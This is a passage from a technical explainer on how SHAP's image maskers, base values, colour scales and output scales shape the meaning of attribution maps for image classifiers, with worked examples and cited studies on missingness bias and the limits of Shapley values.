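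Let $c$ be the fixed picture, $g$ the inpainting procedure and $\tilde x$ a blurred copy of the photograph $x$. The value functions are then

$$v_{\text{const}}(S)=f(x_S,\,c_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{inp}}(S)=f\bigl(x_S,\,g(x_S)\bigr),\qquad v_{\text{blur}}(S)=f(x_S,\,\tilde x_{\bar S}).$$

A constant fill does not depend on the photograph. Inpainting computes the fill from the visible pixels, and blurring computes it from the pixels that are supposed to be hidden.

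### A fixed colour

Filling hidden blocks with a constant colour is the marginal calculation with a single background example, a blank image. This is the crudest form of the independence assumption, because a hidden block gets the same colour whether the visible part shows a beach or a kitchen.

Filling hidden parts with a constant also removes the protection that grouping gave to block totals, because that protection required both independent blocks and hidden values from real data. Even if the left and right halves of photographs were independent, no real photograph has a plain grey right half. The first split therefore already depends on how the classifier reacts to large grey rectangles. Constants are still used, for example in the ResNet50 experiment by Rashid and colleagues.

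The same fill value can mean different colours, depending on whether a program normalises the image before or after masking it. SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer* normalises its photographs before masking, by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation. A fill value of 0 would therefore mean that average colour, a mid-grey with red, green and blue levels of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255. SHAP's ResNet50 notebook normalises after masking, so 0 would mean black. If a report gives only "mask value 0", readers can't tell which picture the model received.

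### Inpainting

Inpainting was developed to repair scratches and remove small objects from pictures. The names of SHAP's two inpainting options, `inpaint_telea` and `inpaint_ns`, match those of two methods in OpenCV, an image-processing library.

Alexandru Telea's method, as described on GitHub, keeps a list of the pixels on the edge of the gap, sets each to a weighted average of the pixels around it, and moves the edge inwards until the gap is full. The Navier–Stokes method uses equations from fluid dynamics to continue lines of equal brightness into the gap, then fills in the colours between them.

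Both methods suit narrow gaps. According to the GitHub description, the radius of the averaging should be close to the thickness of the gap. OpenCV's example uses a radius of 3 pixels to repair thin strokes drawn over a photograph. A block at the fourth level of SHAP's tree is 56 pixels wide. With a radius of 3, the algorithm would fill the middle of the block using only pixels it had already filled in, so the result is a smear of the colours at the border.

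Inpainting is a crude form of conditional filling. It preserves the dependence between neighbouring colours, so it fills a hidden patch of sky with sky, but it doesn't model objects. If the masker hides a dog's nose, inpainting continues the fur across the gap, although a dog's face is far more likely to have a nose there than fur.

Even a better guess at the hidden content would not give the conditional value function, which averages the classifier's output over everything that could be in the gap. Suppose the hidden patch is black in half of the photographs that match the visible part and white in the other half, and the classifier outputs 1 for either colour and 0 for grey. The conditional expectation is 1, but filling the patch with the average colour makes it grey, so the classifier outputs 0.

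### Blurring

SHAP's notebooks use the setting `blur(128,128)`, which replaces each hidden pixel with the average colour of a 128-by-128 box around it. That box covers about a third of a 224-by-224 photograph.

Averaging over a box this large can still leave a trace of what was hidden. For example, if a black photograph has a white square of 56 by 56 pixels at its centre, a box centred on any pixel of the square contains the whole square, which makes up $3{,}136/16{,}384 = 19\%$ of the box. The masker therefore replaces the white square with dark grey, which is still brighter than the distant background. If the model's score is the average brightness of this square, the score is 1 when the square is visible and 0.19 when it is hidden, so the square gets a credit of 0.81, compared with 1 for a black fill.

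A smaller blur kernel leaves more of the original image visible in the hidden region. With a 32-by-32 box, a patch of about 25 by 25 pixels in the middle of the hidden square would stay pure white.

Blurring implements neither the marginal nor the conditional value function, because $v_{\text{blur}}(S)$ depends on information that is not in $x_S$. Its values measure how much the sharp version of a region adds to a version without detail. This is useful for a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds by the texture of their fur. For a classifier that recognises sunsets by a broad band of orange, blurring leaves the band in place, so the band receives a small value.

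The ResNet50 notebook describes `inpaint_telea` as a "blurring technique". The description is misleading, since inpainting never looks at the hidden pixels.

### When the whole image is hidden

The picture with everything hidden fixes the base value, and with it the total that the explainer divides among the regions.

| Masker | What the classifier receives | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| constant | a blank picture | the same for every photograph |
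| blurring | a blurred copy of the photograph | differs between photographs |
| inpainting | depends on a special rule | may differ between photographs |

Inpainting needs a special rule when every pixel is hidden, because there is no visible edge to start from. The rule is not in the masker's documentation. If the masker fills the frame with the photograph's own average colour, for example, the base value differs between photographs. The simplest way to check is to call the masker with every pixel hidden and look at the picture it returns.

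SHAP's partition explainer, in the 2022 copy of its source file, recalculates the base value for each input unless the masker has a fixed background. The values for two photographs with the same prediction can therefore add up to different totals. Suppose a classifier gives two photographs a "dog" score of 0.92, and their blurred copies score 0.05 and 0.40. The values add up to 0.87 for the first photograph and 0.52 for the second. The second photograph's map will look paler on a common colour scale, even though both photographs have the same score.

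A constant avoids this, but the base value is then the classifier's output for a blank picture rather than the average output that background data would give. A classifier that always divides a probability of 1 among its 1,000 classes must do so for plain grey too, and it may give some classes a higher probability than others. The values for those classes then start from a high base.

### What a masker cannot remove

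If a masker replaces a region with pixels identical to the originals, the model's output cannot change, so the region gets a value of zero however much the model relies on it.

Suppose a photograph shows a horizontal grey bar on a white background. The bar has three equal parts, and the model's score is the share of the bar that looks grey, so the prediction for the original photograph is 1. The background always stays visible. Assume that inpainting restores a hidden part exactly if there is grey on both sides of the gap. Otherwise, it fills the gap with white or a blend of grey and white, and the part no longer counts as grey.

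| Fill and method | Left | Middle | Right | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the bar's grey, Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| inpainting, Shapley values | 7/18 | 4/18 | 7/18 | 0 |
| inpainting, tree {{left, middle}, right} | 5/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 0 |

With a grey fill, the hidden bar looks exactly like the visible one, so the score is 1 in every coalition. Every Shapley value is therefore 0, and the map is blank even though the model uses only this bar.

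Inpainting lowers the middle's value because the masker restores the middle whenever both ends are visible. Showing the middle after both ends therefore adds nothing, while showing the second end before the middle adds 2/3, a third for the end itself and a third for the restored middle. The model treats all three parts alike, so the higher values of the ends come from the masker. In a photograph, the same effect can make the interior of a clear sky or a plain wall look unimportant and emphasise its edges.

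The fill can also reverse the sign of a Shapley value, as in the example of fever and cough. Suppose a model's score is the brightness of one region, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that brightness is 0.5. If the fill has brightness $c$, the region's Shapley value is $0.5-c$, which is +0.5 with a black fill, 0 with mid-grey and −0.5 with white.

Integrated gradients, a method that uses a network's derivatives, has the same weakness. It moves gradually from a reference picture $r$ to the photograph and gives pixel $i$ the credit

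$$(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+t(x-r)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The factor in front is zero for every pixel that matches the reference, so black pixels never get credit when the reference is black. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found in 2020 that these maps can change considerably with the colour of the reference, according to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). SHAP's developers therefore knew of the problem by 2020.

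### What masked pixels do to a convolutional network

A black patch may also count as evidence for something else, in which case the output reflects the patch rather than the absence of what it covers. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

They measured it with 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. From each photograph they removed more and more patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in random order or starting with the most or least relevant ones. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, they blacked out the patches. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they left the patches out of the input.

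Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted the convolutional network's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of a photograph was black, most of its new predictions were far from the original class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The transformer's prediction stayed the same until much more of the photograph was black, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class.

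If hiding parts of an image makes the score collapse, Shapley values give credit to every part that must stay visible to prevent the collapse. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs in ordinary photographs by the head alone, but its "dog" score falls from 1 to 0 when any quadrant is black. Only the complete photograph scores 1, so each quadrant gets 1/4, with or without SHAP's tree. A quadrant of empty sky gets as much credit as the one with the head. These values correctly describe the classifier's behaviour on partly black pictures, but they don't show how it recognises dogs in ordinary photographs.

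Jain and colleagues tested how the fill colour affects LIME's explanations. They explained the same predictions with eight colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed only slightly more than randomly chosen ones. The transformer's explanations necessarily agreed, because its hidden patches were left out instead of being filled with a colour.

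In a further, more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. They compared four rankings for each network: its own, one from a network of the same design trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. For ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. For the transformer, its own ranking changed them most often, followed by the ranking from the network of the same design. The deletion score used to compare image trees relies on the same kind of removal, so it may not distinguish a good map from a random one when a network has strong missingness bias.

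These results are for LIME, and the partition explainer masks images differently. It hides large rectangles first, which look less like a crossword than scattered black squares do. However, Jain and colleagues report similar conclusions for other patch sizes, irregular segments and other fills. Both explainers calculate their values from the model's outputs on masked images, so SHAP can't correct outputs that the mask has distorted.

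The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and Jain and colleagues trained them with only random crops and horizontal flips. When they retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out, the bias fell sharply and its own explanation became clearly better than the other three. Many later training recipes erase or paste over parts of photographs, which should also reduce the bias. The size of the bias in a current classifier is therefore unknown until someone measures it.

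*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows that the problem persists in older networks still in use. In its examples, ResNet-50 assigns partly masked photographs to plausible but wrong classes, while transformers that discard the masked patches still classify them correctly. The paper presents these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

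### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can run with patches missing because it turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Deleting a patch's token hides the patch without the need to choose a fill colour, and without adding a black shape that the model could treat as part of the image. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so patches can't be deleted from its input.

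Jain and colleagues' main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removing patches. Transformers are also more robust to hidden regions in general, so the comparison alone does not show how much of the benefit comes from deleting tokens.

Deleting tokens also does not turn the output into a conditional expectation. A transformer trained only on complete photographs has never processed a partial set of tokens, so its output for one is still an extrapolation, even if it looks reasonable. Ordinary training does not teach a model to estimate the conditional expectation, but the surrogates that Frye and colleagues trained on masked images do learn to estimate it.

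SHAP's image masker fills pixels, so using deletion with the partition explainer requires custom code. The tree also needs to change, because some of its cuts run through the middle of tokens. A 224-by-224 photograph has 14 patches of 16 pixels along each side. SHAP's first two cuts produce quadrants of 7 by 7 patches, but the next two produce squares 56 pixels wide, which is three and a half patches. A tree built on the 14-by-14 grid of patches avoids this by splitting each row or column of 7 patches into 3 and 4.

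### Painting in a plausible replacement

A generative network can fill a hidden part of an image with whole objects. Chang and colleagues proposed this for explaining image classifiers in 2019. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can now produce far more convincing results. The classifier's average output over many fills approximates $v_{\text{cond}}$, as with the generative model that Frye and colleagues used for digits.

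*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) raises two objections to filling hidden regions with a generative model. Training the model takes a lot of compute, and the model may restore what the mask was supposed to hide, such as a dog's snout.

Under the conditional value function, a repainted snout is not a leak, because the rest of the dog already implies one. But if the classifier uses the snout, the unchanged score hides this. A blurring masker copies information from the hidden pixels, while a generative network works only from the visible ones, so it may paint in a different snout, or a muzzle.

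The generator's errors are harder to detect. If its training photographs contained many dogs and few foxes, it may complete a fox's body with a dog's head. The dog's head lowers the classifier's "fox" score, which raises the value assigned to the fox's real head. A map cannot show whether such a value comes from the classifier or the generator.

Balasubramanian also objects to Jain and colleagues' approach of retraining the classifier on masked pictures. Retraining removes the shift between training data and masked data, but the explanation then describes the new network rather than the original. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and may be infeasible if the shapes of the masks vary widely. Training with masks is a better solution for developers who can do it from the start and then deploy that same network.

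### The case for simple fills

Simple maskers take little computation. A blurred copy doesn't depend on the coalition, so the explainer computes it only once per photograph, while inpainting has to be redone for every coalition. In SHAP's ResNet50 notebook, explaining two photographs took about 10 seconds with inpainting and 100 evaluations per photograph, and about 17 seconds with blurring and 5,000 evaluations per photograph. The inpainting run came first and may include some start-up time, but the notebook also describes blurring as much faster.

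A generative network is even slower. If it took one second per image and generated ten images for each coalition, the default 500 evaluations would take about 83 minutes for one photograph.

Simple fills are also easy to reproduce. One line of code can specify the colour or blur kernel exactly, and other researchers can see what the classifier received by looking at the masked images. Reproducing a generative fill requires the same trained network, settings and random seed. A grey rectangle is unrealistic, but it adds no invented objects to the image.

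Simple fills fail in predictable ways, so it makes sense to run the explainer with several colours. A grey object that is missing from the map under a grey fill will usually appear under black or white. The maps can also be averaged. If the tree is the same for every colour and the explainer works through all of it, additivity makes the averaged values exactly equal to the values for the average of the value functions. With a limited budget, the explainer divides different blocks for each colour, so the two are only approximately equal.

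However, averaging can hide disagreement between fills. In the brightness example, black and white fills give the same region values of +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Separate maps would show that the region matters and that the sign of its value depends on the fill.

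## What does a positive or negative value for a region mean?

A region's value is positive if showing the region instead of its replacement raised the chosen class's output, on average over the coalitions that the partition tree allows. It is negative if showing the region lowered that output on average. For a class $c$ and a block $R$ that lies $k$ splits below the top of the tree, the value is

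$$\phi_c(R)=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{Q}\bigl[v_c(Q\cup R)-v_c(Q)\bigr].$$

Here $v_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. Each split on the way down to $R$ separates the block containing $R$ from a sibling block, and the sum runs over the $2^k$ ways of showing or hiding these siblings.

In the photograph with a "dog" score of 0.92, the upper left quarter lies two splits down, so it has four contexts:

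| Right half | Lower left quarter | Score before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 → 0.60 | +0.50 |
| hidden | shown | 0.12 → 0.70 | +0.58 |
| shown | hidden | 0.20 → 0.80 | +0.60 |
| shown | shown | 0.30 → 0.92 | +0.62 |

The quarter's value is the average of the four changes, 0.575, which summarises them well because they are all positive and similar in size. This formula holds once the explainer has reached the block in every context. Until then, part of the value is only a share of a larger block's credit.

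The sign of a value can mean something different in maps from other methods. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a positive value in a gradient map means that increasing the pixel's colour values would raise the class's probability. A SHAP value is based on comparing the pixel with its replacement, so a positive value doesn't mean that making the pixel brighter would raise the output further.

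### Reading SHAP's image plot

SHAP's plotting function, `shap.plots.image`, takes one array of values for each explained output. It draws the original picture on the left and one panel per class beside it, each with a faint grey copy of the picture in the background. According to SHAP's README, red pixels increase the model's output and blue pixels decrease it. The README's example uses handwritten digits and has ten panels for each picture, one for every digit from 0 to 9. Red pixels in the "3" panel therefore increase the output for "3", even if the picture shows an 8.

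The values in a panel add up to the prediction for that class minus the class's base value. A panel can be mostly red even if the network gives the class a very low probability. For example, a probability of 0.03 and a base value of 0.001 give a positive total of 0.029.

The plotting code on the website Snyk, which appears to be a copy of SHAP's own from 2024 or earlier, sets one colour scale for all the images and classes in a plot. It adds up the values of each pixel's three colour channels, takes the absolute values of these sums, and finds their 99.9th percentile. The scale runs from the negative of this number to the number itself. Values beyond either end get the same colour as that end.

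A plot of two 224-by-224 photographs and four classes contains 401,408 values, so about 401 of them can lie beyond the ends of the scale. A block of 14 by 28 pixels has 392 values for one class, so if one such block is far stronger than everything else in the plot, all of it can lie beyond the scale, and its colour won't show how much stronger it is.

Colour also represents credit per pixel, not a region's total credit. Suppose a block of 56 by 56 pixels has a total of 0.30, or about 0.0001 per pixel, and a block of 14 by 28 pixels has a total of 0.10, or about 0.00026 per pixel. The small block looks much redder, although it has only a third of the large block's credit. To compare regions, readers have to add up the pixel values in each.

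### Scores and probabilities

Most image classifiers first calculate a raw score $z_c$ for each class, also called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The sign of a region's value can depend on which of the two the explainer receives. Suppose there are only two classes, both with a score of 0 while a region is hidden, and showing the region moves the scores to 2 and 3:

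| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 → 2 | 0 → 3 |
| Change in score | +2 | +3 |
| Probability | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| Change in probability | −0.23 | +0.23 |

The region raises class A's score, but it raises class B's score more. For class A, the region is therefore correctly shown in red on a map of raw scores and in blue on a map of probabilities.

Since the probabilities of all classes add up to 1 in every coalition, a region's values across all classes add up to zero. A region that is red for one class must be blue for at least one other, though the plot may not include that class. Raw scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If showing a region adds 5 to all 1,000 scores, the region is red in every panel of a score map, but the probabilities don't change.

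Softmax also changes the relative sizes of the values. For example, two regions might add 5 and 2 to class A's score and nothing to class B's, with both scores starting at 0. Their values for class A are then 5 and 2 on the score scale but about 0.31 and 0.19 on the probability scale, because each region can raise the probability less once the other is visible.

SHAP's own examples use both probabilities and raw scores. The ResNet50 notebook loads its network from Keras with default settings and explains the direct output. According to Keras' *ResNet models*, the default final step is softmax, so the notebook explains probabilities. The function in the MobileNetV2 notebook also returns the network's direct output, but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.mobilenetv2* shows that this network ends in a linear layer without softmax, so that notebook explains raw scores. According to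 an answer in the forum thread *Torchvision models dont have softmax layer?*, these models omit softmax because the loss function used to train them applies it.

The two notebooks explain the same photograph of an egret, but the sizes of their values aren't comparable, and a difference in sign doesn't necessarily mean that the networks disagree. For a fairer comparison, a user can load the Keras network with `classifier_activation=None`, which returns raw scores, or add softmax to the PyTorch function. The user would also have to match the number of evaluations, which is 5,000 for the most detailed Keras map and 10,000 for the PyTorch map.

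The tutorial *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* describes red pixels as increasing the probability of a class. This is true of the Keras example, but not always of the PyTorch one. The README's wording, "the model's output", is accurate for both.

### What a blue region can be

A blue region may contain evidence for another class. With probabilities, a region can be blue even if it supports the class in the panel, as long as it supports a rival class more strongly. With raw scores, a region is blue only if showing it lowers the class's own score on average. Explaining the rival class in the same run is a simple check. If the region is strongly red there, competition between the classes is a plausible explanation.

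Blue can also mark the evidence for a correct answer. Rashid and colleagues explained a network that recognises features of faces, such as brown hair. For a person with black hair, the network correctly gave a lower "brown hair" score than it gave with everything hidden. The total to divide among the regions was therefore negative, and the regions that led the network to this correct answer were blue.

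In other cases, a region's sign comes from the replacement used to hide it. Jain and colleagues found that black patches pushed a convolutional network towards classes such as "crossword puzzle". When a black fill is used to explain the "crossword puzzle" output, hiding a patch of grass may therefore raise the score and give the grass a negative value, even if nothing in the grass counts as evidence against that class. If the region changes from blue to pale or red under another masker, its negative value depends on the replacement.

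An interaction between regions can also make one of them blue. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a husky a "wolf" score of 0.3. For simplicity, divide the photograph into the head and the neck, which has grey fur and a collar:

| Visible | "Wolf" score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| neck only | 0.2 |
| head only | 0.6 |
| head and neck | 0.3 |

On its own, the neck raises the wolf score by 0.2, perhaps because the fur looks like a wolf's. Once the head is visible, the neck lowers the score by 0.3, perhaps because the collar now suggests a dog. The neck's value is the average, −0.05. The neck has a fairly large effect in both contexts, and the direction depends on whether the head is visible, so "weak evidence against a wolf" would be a poor summary.

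### What a pale region can hide

If the neck alone had raised the score to 0.3 instead of 0.2, its value would be exactly zero, even though revealing it would raise the score by 0.3 in one context and lower it by 0.3 in the other. A pale region in the plot can therefore have strong effects that cancel across coalitions.

Effects can also cancel inside an unsplit block, and more evaluations may reveal this by dividing the block. They can't reveal cancellation across coalitions, because zero is then the correct final value. Four model runs provide a partial check for a single region. Two measure the effect of showing the region with everything else hidden, and two measure it with everything else visible. If the two effects have opposite signs, the region's effect reverses with context, which the average doesn't show. Even if the signs agree, the effect may still reverse when only part of the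 rest of the image is visible.

A region can also look pale because its credit is spread over a large block, or because another class in the same plot has values large enough to stretch the colour scale.

### Interaction values

Shapley interaction values report the joint effect of two regions separately. For the head and the neck, the interaction is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each visible alone, plus the score with neither:

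$$0.3-0.6-0.2+0=-0.5 .$$

This is how far the joint effect falls short of the sum of the separate effects. Sivill and Flach's method for forming groups tests whether this same quantity is zero. The ordinary Shapley values divide the interaction equally between the two regions:

| | Effect alone | Half of the interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Neck | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

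The neck's value is negative only because it includes half of the interaction. Reporting the two regions' separate effects (0.6 and 0.2, the latter for the neck) alongside the interaction (−0.5) makes this visible, and the three numbers still add up to 0.3.

With $n$ regions, the interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ depends on which of the others are visible. The Shapley interaction index averages over these possibilities:

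$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights add up to 1, so $I_{ij}$ is an average in which positive and negative interactions can cancel out. It also doesn't separate out effects that require three or more regions together. It takes more effort to calculate and read, since sixteen squares have 120 pairs and an exact calculation uses all 65,536 coalitions of the squares.

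Computing the interaction between two sibling blocks in a partition tree requires no additional model runs, because the explainer already needs the outputs with neither block visible, with each alone and with both to split their parent block. At the first split of the dog photograph, the output is 0.10 with neither half visible, 0.70 with only the left, 0.20 with only the right and 0.92 with both, so the interaction is $0.92-0.70-0.20+0.10=0.12$. This is small compared with the left half's value of 0.66, so the left half has nearly the same effect whether or not the right half is visible.

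Interactions also depend on the output scale. In the earlier example, two regions add 5 and 2 to a class's score, and they don't interact on the score scale. The class's probability is 0.50 with neither region visible, 0.993 with only the first, 0.881 with only the second, and 0.999 with both. On the probability scale, softmax alone therefore creates an interaction of −0.375.

### Why this class and not that one?

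A red region in the "egret" panel shows only that the region raised the egret's probability. The same region may have raised the crane's probability even more and lowered that of other birds. The red regions in SHAP's ResNet50 notebook therefore aren't enough to support its claim that the bump over the bird's neck decided between egret and crane, heron or flamingo. SHAP's *image plot* example explains only the most probable class, so its maps provide even less information about the alternatives.

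To answer the question, one can explain the difference between the two classes' raw scores. The value function becomes $v_{\text{egret}}(S)-v_{\text{crane}}(S)$, and by additivity each region's value is the difference between its two separate values. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Region | Egret score | Crane score | Egret minus crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| neck | +3 | +1 | +2 |
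| body | +4 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| water | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| total | +8 | +6.5 | +1.5 |

The body has the largest value in the egret column, but it raises the crane's score slightly more. Only the neck favours the egret over the crane. The water raises both scores equally, so the difference is zero even though the water affects the network's output.

Raw scores are well suited to this because the difference between two of them has a direct meaning:

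$$z_{\text{egret}}-z_{\text{crane}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{egret}}}{p_{\text{crane}}}.$$

If the two classes have equal base scores, a total of 1.5 means that the network assigns egret $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$ times the probability of crane. The other 998 classes do not affect this ratio. A user whose model returns only probabilities can subtract their logarithms to get the same difference in scores.

The difference between the probabilities lacks this property. Suppose the scores are 2 for egret, 0 for crane and 5 for speedboat while a region is hidden. Showing the region lowers the speedboat's score to 0 and leaves the birds' scores unchanged. The egret's probability minus the crane's rises from 0.04 to 0.68, so the region would get a large positive value, even though it did nothing to distinguish the two birds, whose raw scores still differ by 2.

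When the number of model evaluations is limited, a user can subtract the two maps if both classes were explained in the same run, because the explainer then divided the same blocks for both. Maps from separate runs may have different blocks. Explaining the difference between the two class scores directly is often more efficient, since the explainer then prioritises blocks that affect that difference. Comparing egret with crane, heron and flamingo takes three such differences, and a region's sign can vary between them.

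### Comparing maps and adding up regions

The same shade of red can stand for different values in two plots, because SHAP's image plot function chooses the color scale separately for each plot. A SHAP contributor ran into this while explaining one image at several stages of a network's training, to see how the network forgot what it had learned. In a proposed code change on GitHub, *introduce max_val parameter in image plot #2848*, the contributor wrote that the changing scale made the sequence of maps visually meaningless. According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.47.0 of March 2025 added the option as `vmax`, which lets users set the same limit for every plot.

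A shared scale makes the panels visually comparable, but their totals may still differ because their base values can differ. With blurring, for example, each photograph has its own base value, and classes can have different base values within one photograph. A useful report therefore gives the prediction and base value for every panel and labels them as scores or probabilities.

If a region is a block in the tree, its pixel values sum to the block's credit. Sums over hand-drawn outlines are less exact, because Rashid and colleagues' formula and SHAP's explainer both spread an unsplit block's credit evenly over its pixels. If an unsplit block has a credit of 0.3 and a quarter of its pixels lie inside the outline of a dog, the block adds 0.075 to the dog's sum, even if the whole effect came from the sofa beside the dog. It helps to report separately how much of the sum comes from blocks that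 cross the outline.

Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the values may no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It also makes the result depend more on how finely the explainer divided the image. If one half of a block raises the output by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the sum of absolute values is 0 before the split and 0.6 after it. The order of the two steps also matters, because adding the halves before taking the absolute value gives 0 even after the split.

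Absolute values make sense for finding regions that matter in either direction. In the "brown hair" map of a person with black hair, ranking by absolute value puts the most strongly negative regions first, while ranking from the highest to the lowest signed value puts them last, behind pixels that had no effect. Rashid and colleagues took this approach for two gradient-based methods because absolute values scored better than signed ones. They left out two common measures of accuracy because these rely on non-negative values and don't work well with Shapley values.

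### Evidence on how people read the signs

Rashid and colleagues' study with 20 graduate students does not establish whether people understand signed maps. The students ranked maps by helpfulness and afterwards confirmed that they understood the task, but they did not have to explain what a blue region meant or predict how hiding it would change the output. A participant could prefer a map for its sharp edges and still misread its colours. The 30 people in Lundberg and Lee's study divided a sickness score between two symptoms, which tests whether people find the division fair rather than whether they can read a map.

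There is some anecdotal evidence of misreading even in texts that teach SHAP. The ResNet50 notebook describes a map for one class as a comparison between classes, and the online tutorial describes every output as a probability. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a map and asking whether hiding a given region would raise or lower the class's output on average. The test would need to include some regions with mixed effects, where hiding the region raises the output on average but lowers it in the complete photograph, or the reverse.

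## Can the values be read as causes?

Suppose an X-ray classifier gives a patient a "disease" score of 0.80, and a small region at the edge of the picture, where the hospital prints a marker, has a value of +0.35. A reader could draw three causal conclusions:

- The classifier uses the marker.
- Removing or altering the marker would lower the score by 0.35.
- What the region shows is a cause of the disease.

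Any of these can be true while the others are false. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates such claims by defining when an input is irrelevant. An input is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is causally irrelevant if changing its value in the world would not change the distribution of the label. In one of the paper's examples, $X$ causes $M$, and $M$ alone determines $Y$. A model can predict $Y$ perfectly from $M$ and ignore $X$, even though $X$ is a cause of $Y$.

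### Does the model use the region?

Hiding a region and running the classifier again is an experiment on the classifier. Janzing and colleagues make this precise by separating the true features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but a masker sets some of the numbers by hand. In causal inference, $\text{do}(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone sets instead of merely observing. With this notation,

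$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X_S=x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Here $Y$ is the algorithm's output, not the disease. The only causal knowledge the formula requires is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

A nonzero marginal value proves that the model depends on the input. If a region's pixels never affected the output, every contribution would be zero, and so would their average. The same argument works for SHAP's constant and blurred fills, provided the explainer has separated the region from its neighbours. If it hasn't, the region's value may only be an equal share of a larger block's credit.

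The argument fails for inpainting, because showing one region changes what the masker paints into another. Suppose a classifier uses only region B, and inpainting can restore B from the neighbouring region A. The score is 0 when both regions are hidden and 1 otherwise. A and B each get a Shapley value of 1/2, although the classifier ignores A. Conditional filling can give credit to an ignored input for the same reason.

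A value of zero proves much less, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Raskutti and colleagues treat this as a logical gap but do not claim that cancellation is common.

An input can also have no effect at one value and a large effect at another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example $f=\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$, which is zero at $x_1=0.25$ and 1 at $x_1=0$. To find out whether a model uses an input, *InstaSHAP* recommends checking whether the input's Shapley values vary across many predictions.

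### Inputs that cannot change the prediction

Even a correct nonzero value may reflect situations other than the one in the photograph. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, base their objection on sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed.

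The example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The output equals $x_2$ if $x_1=1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. For instance, if $x_1$ is 1 for photographs taken by day and 0 for those taken at night, the model uses $x_2$ by day and $x_3$ at night.

For the input (1,0,1), the output is 0. Fixing $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ guarantees this, so the night-time clue $x_3$ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless

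$$\phi_3=\tfrac13\bigl(\tfrac34-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac16\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac16\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\bigr)+\tfrac13(0-0)=\tfrac18 .$$

The input (1,1,1) gives an output of 1 and has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{x_1,x_2\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$, so all three inputs are relevant. But $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of zero because its contributions cancel.

Correlation does not cause this, because the inputs are independent and the marginal and conditional value functions therefore agree. The 1/8 arises because a clue of $x_3=1$ raises the output at night, and the background data include night photographs. The value correctly helps explain why this output differs from the average, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what determined the prediction for this daytime photograph.

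*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example in which the Shapley values are harder to defend. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, the output is −1/2 for $x_2=0$ and 3/2 for $x_2=1$. For the input (1,1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley value is zero. All the credit, 1/4, goes to $x_2$, although changing $x_2$ would leave the output at 1.

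Later papers extend these examples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some Boolean functions give irrelevant inputs larger values than relevant ones. According to *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), an irrelevant input can even have the largest absolute value. These proofs show that such models exist, but they do not measure how often trained networks behave this way. The 2023 paper lists the distribution of such functions as an open question.

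### A value function based on sufficiency

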